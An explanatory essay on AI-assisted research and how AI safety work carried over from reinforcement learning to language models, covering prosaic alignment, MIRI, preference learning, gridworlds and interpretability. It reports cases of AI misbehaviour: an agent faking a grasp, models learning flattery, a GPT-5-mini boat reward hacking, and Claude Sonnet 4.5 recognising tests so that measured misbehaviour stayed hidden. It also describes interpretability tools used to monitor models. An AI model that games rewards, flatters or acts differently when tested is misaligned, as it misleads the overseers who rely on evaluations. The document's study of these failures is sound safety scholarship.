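AI systems now do some of the work of testing ideas. Globaia summarizes a 2026 estimate by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, mainly AI that helps researchers rather than working alone. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

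This is evidence of faster work on the leading approach, which Anthropic builds. Whether neglected approaches benefit as much depends on what makes them expensive to test. The smaller runs in Zhao and colleagues' study each took eight chips about 16 hours, or 128 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, 19 such runs would cost about $4,900. If each change also took a researcher 20 hours to program, at $75 an hour, labor would add $28,500. AI that did 90% of the programming would reduce the total from about $33,400 to $7,700, so the same budget would cover more than four times as many ideas.

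An approach that lacks good software should gain the most from this, because programming makes up more of its cost. But the saving applies mainly to small tests. Training a model as large as the current leading ones costs far more in chips than in programming, and a neglected approach may need a training run of that size before researchers take it seriously. METR's estimate doesn't separate these costs, so it can't show whether AI is widening the range of approaches or only speeding up work on the current one.

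Automated research could also weaken Sutton's lesson. Methods that depend on hand-crafting fall behind partly because researchers' time has grown much more slowly than computation. Patel suggested to Sutton that millions of automated researchers would change this, because their number would grow with computation. Detailed, hand-crafted solutions might then be worth building. Sutton doubted that such researchers would do better by adding knowledge than by learning from experience. But he said that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

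## How did AI safety research fare when the leading approach changed?

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Many work on *alignment*, which means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. The systems that worry them most don't exist yet, so they have to guess what those systems will be like. In 2016 the obvious guess was a reinforcement learning agent, like the programs then learning to play Go and Atari games. By 2022 most attention had moved to language models, and only some of the earlier safety work was still useful.

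### Betting on known techniques

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, argued that alignment research should concentrate on *prosaic* AGI, meaning a system that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, without claiming it was the most likely outcome. He argued that if someone built such a system tomorrow, nobody would know how to align it. Building it would let researchers work several times faster, but it wouldn't show them where to start, because it contained no new ideas.

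Not knowing which design would be used was a smaller obstacle to safety research than it seemed. If the most likely of several possible designs has a 40% chance of being used, a researcher who prepares for it gets, on average, at least 40% of the benefit of knowing the right design in advance. Not knowing therefore reduces the expected benefit by at most a factor of 2.5. Readers pointed out that this holds for the first researcher, and that a large group should divide its work among several designs, as in the models of dividing research effort.

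Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if advanced AI arrives within 15 years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If the chance of that is 15%, about 64% of the value of today's work comes from the early scenario (1.5 / (1.5 + 0.85)). AGI that arrives early is also more likely to use existing techniques. If prosaic AGI turned out to be impossible to align, it would be important to find out early, because safety would then depend on persuading people not to build it.

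He expected reinforcement learning to be the main training method. Language models instead learned mostly by prediction, and reinforcement learning became prominent again in 2024. But his broader bet on scaled-up neural networks has been right so far, and he designed his argument to hold even if he was wrong about the details.

### Theory that doesn't depend on the method

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Its 2014 agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, therefore covered general questions, such as how an agent should reason about logical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and why it would let people correct it. Soares later used chess to explain the strategy. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited speed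 could play perfectly, decades before any machine played well. Soares argued that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is still confused about the problem itself.

MIRI's 2016 agenda was closer to Christiano's position than people sometimes remember. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk about that agenda, starts from the possibility that AGI will share many qualities with existing machine learning systems. But Taylor et al. (2016) required solutions to work for systems far more capable than any that existed, and rejected solutions that depend on a system never discovering a particular fact or thinking of a particular strategy.

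Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, objected that Christiano tended to assume a system trained to do something would do exactly that. Yudkowsky thought the system would mostly do it but also have strange quirks, which could be dangerous if the system were very capable.

Developers of language models have used very little of the mathematics from MIRI's 2014 agenda. In 2024, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. But the idea of *corrigibility*, a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down, has lasted, and researchers now test language models for it. MIRI's supporters can reply that MIRI was preparing for systems more capable than today's, so its theory hasn't yet been properly tested.

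### Preparing for a different kind of system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that some researchers should prepare for AI that works like the human brain. In a 2022 essay series, he divided the brain into a large part that learns during a person's life and a smaller, mostly inborn part that supplies drives and rewards. The smaller part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. If engineers copy the learning part, they will still have to choose the rewards. Byrnes therefore wants to understand how the inborn part produces things like compassion, so that engineers could build something similar.

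His argument holds even if this kind of system isn't the most likely one, as long as it is plausible and preparing for it would take longer than the warning people will get. In 2025 he wrote that he expects AGI to come from a new approach that looks unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses people. If he is right, waiting for that approach to take the lead would leave almost no time for safety work. But researchers who start now can't test their ideas on such a system, so they could spend years on details that turn out to be wrong.

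*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) argued for older methods. If people want an ad-selection AI to obey the law, an expert system could remove the illegal choices, such as showing gambling ads to minors, before another program picks the most profitable one. Holtman expected a machine learning researcher to propose training a neural network to translate laws into rules instead, which would turn a demand that companies could already meet into an unsolved research problem. Filtering out illegal choices works well when a program chooses from a list, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that writes its own code, because nobody can list the agent's possible actions and their legal consequences beforehand.

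### Learning from human preferences

The safety method that carried over most successfully began with simulated robots and Atari games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents for goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people two clips of an agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to give the clips scores *R*₁ and *R*₂ that fitted the answers:

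*P*(a person prefers clip 1) = *e*^(*R*₁) / (*e*^(*R*₁) + *e*^(*R*₂))

If clip 1 scores one point higher than clip 2, people should prefer it 73% of the time. The agent then learned to get high scores through reinforcement learning. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips.

The formula works for anything that people can compare. OpenAI applied it to short pieces of text in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. In 2022, people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Christiano also moved to language models. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with him, says he went from a doctorate in learning theory to alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. Since 2023, some developers have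 used the comparisons without reinforcement learning, the kind of training that the method was designed for.

The main weakness of training on human approval also carried over to language models. In one early experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Language models trained this way similarly learned to flatter people.

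Critics add that preference training helped turn language models into profitable products and may have sped up the race to build stronger ones. Christiano replied in 2023 that this effect was probably modest. Both sides agree that the method transferred to language models but disagree about whether that was good for safety.

### Small worlds and old problems

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented nine small grid worlds, each designed to isolate one safety problem for reinforcement learning agents. In some of them, the agent could see one score, the reward, while a second, hidden score measured what the designers wanted. For example, a boat earned reward for crossing arrows on a circular track, so it could collect reward by going back and forth without finishing a lap.

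*AI Safety Gridworlds* left out interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), reward learning, and scalable oversight (supervising systems when people can't check everything they do). All three later became major subjects in language model safety. Researchers in its own field kept using *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still listed it among the main benchmarks, along with Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to avoid collisions. But neither was much use to people building language models.

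The problems outlasted the test worlds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five and explained them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to work faster (side effects), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It can't ask a person about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

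Most of these problems seemed remote from language models that only answered questions, but they became practical again once the models could act. By April 2026 there was enough work on one of them, reward hacking, for a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its model Claude, in tests and in the company's own use. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated the previous year's priorities partly because of the spread of autonomous agents.

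Çağatan and Zhao (2026) brought back the gridworlds as text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They gave language models the grid and the available moves but no description of the goal. GPT-5-mini's boat ended up moving back and forth between two squares, although its reasoning had described the oscillation. It scored 12.7 on the hidden measure, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4, close to the maximum. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden measure, because the models settled on a rewarded behavior before discovering the intended one.

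Ignorance of the task probably explains some of this. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which closed just over half of the gap with the best model. They also found that a model could score well by accident. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being interrupted, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. A language model's written reasoning can reveal such a mistake, whereas researchers in 2017 could see only their agents' moves.

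### Interpretability moves to transformers

In the late 2010s Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron at a time. Some neurons had a clear function, but one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Their leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated things.

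When Olah and others moved to transformers, they kept the goal and much of the theory. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their 2021 plan to reverse-engineer a transformer the way a programmer might turn a finished program back into readable code. Because of superposition, many researchers then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's internal activity into simpler features.

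Hopes for interpretability research were still high in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared its goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

By the end of the year, a leading team at Google DeepMind had changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team was disappointed by progress toward complete reverse-engineering. The researchers had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity. They later concluded that this measure had taught them little about whether the tools were useful. For example, they had expected classifiers built from the simpler features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

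Their example of a better method came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave, but it had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. They found the most effective pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

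Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team said it used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but now favors work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were working well enough for Anthropic to use them in monitoring, though not as its main safeguard.

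*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, which uses two copies of a language model. The first copy learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training didn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

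Tractability was only one reason for the change. Lindsey also mentions that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that investigators need to explain real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Still, the team moved toward what was working, much as researchers do elsewhere in machine learning. The team may also have tied its tools more closely to the leading approach, since a method that has a copy of the model describe its own activity won't transfer easily to a system that can't write.

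Some researchers think the field is giving up too soon on fully understanding neural networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends that goal and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that accurately describe what a network does. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and Olah misread InceptionV1. Ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, raised the share of neurons in its last layer that people can easily interpret from almost none to at least 99%. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of what neurons do can be assigned to one main job per neuron. Many neurons that seem to detect a mixture of unrelated things actually detect related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

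If Cammarata is right, researchers carried a mistaken theory from image networks to transformers and spent years on tools for a problem that hardly existed. His figures depend on where he draws the line between a neuron doing one job and doing two, and they come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, also found that neurons are sparse and predictable. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. But a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability, so the discarded activity could still matter. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still need to learn how billions of them work together.

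### How much to spend on alternatives

In 2022 the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside predicted roughly this record. They compared changes of approach to tsunamis, and said that algorithms are lost but datasets, research communities and a culture of safety survive. They argued that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could have trained people who were still useful in 2022, but could hardly have invented a technique that was. They also expected large models to transform reinforcement learning, which happened from 2024, and warned that safety methods for reinforcement learning might not survive the change.

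How a field should divide its effort depends heavily on how much work carries over from one approach to another. Suppose approaches A, B and C have chances of 60%, 25% and 15% of producing the systems that matter, and four times the effort on an approach gives twice the safety benefit. If nothing carries over, the best split is about 81% on A, 14% on B and 5% on C. If a fifth of all work on one approach is also useful for the others, the best choice is to put everything on A. These percentages depend on the assumptions, but it makes sense to concentrate more on the likeliest approach when more work carries over, because some of that work will still be useful if another approach produces the systems that matter.

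The record therefore supports Christiano's strategy for most of the field, but it covers only one change, which happened within deep learning. Preference comparisons moved easily from robots to text partly because neural networks learned from them in both cases. Much less might carry over to the kind of system Byrnes expects, which would strengthen his case for doing some separate work now. His work is also cheap to support, because it needs a few people thinking about neuroscience rather than access to the largest models. Google DeepMind's team is skeptical of long-term bets without clear milestones, though it doesn't want everyone to stop working on full reverse-engineering.

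Safety research can also carry over to a new approach without making that approach safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. MIRI made the same distinction in 2016 when it asked for solutions that would keep working on far more capable systems, and no one has yet shown that any method can meet that standard.
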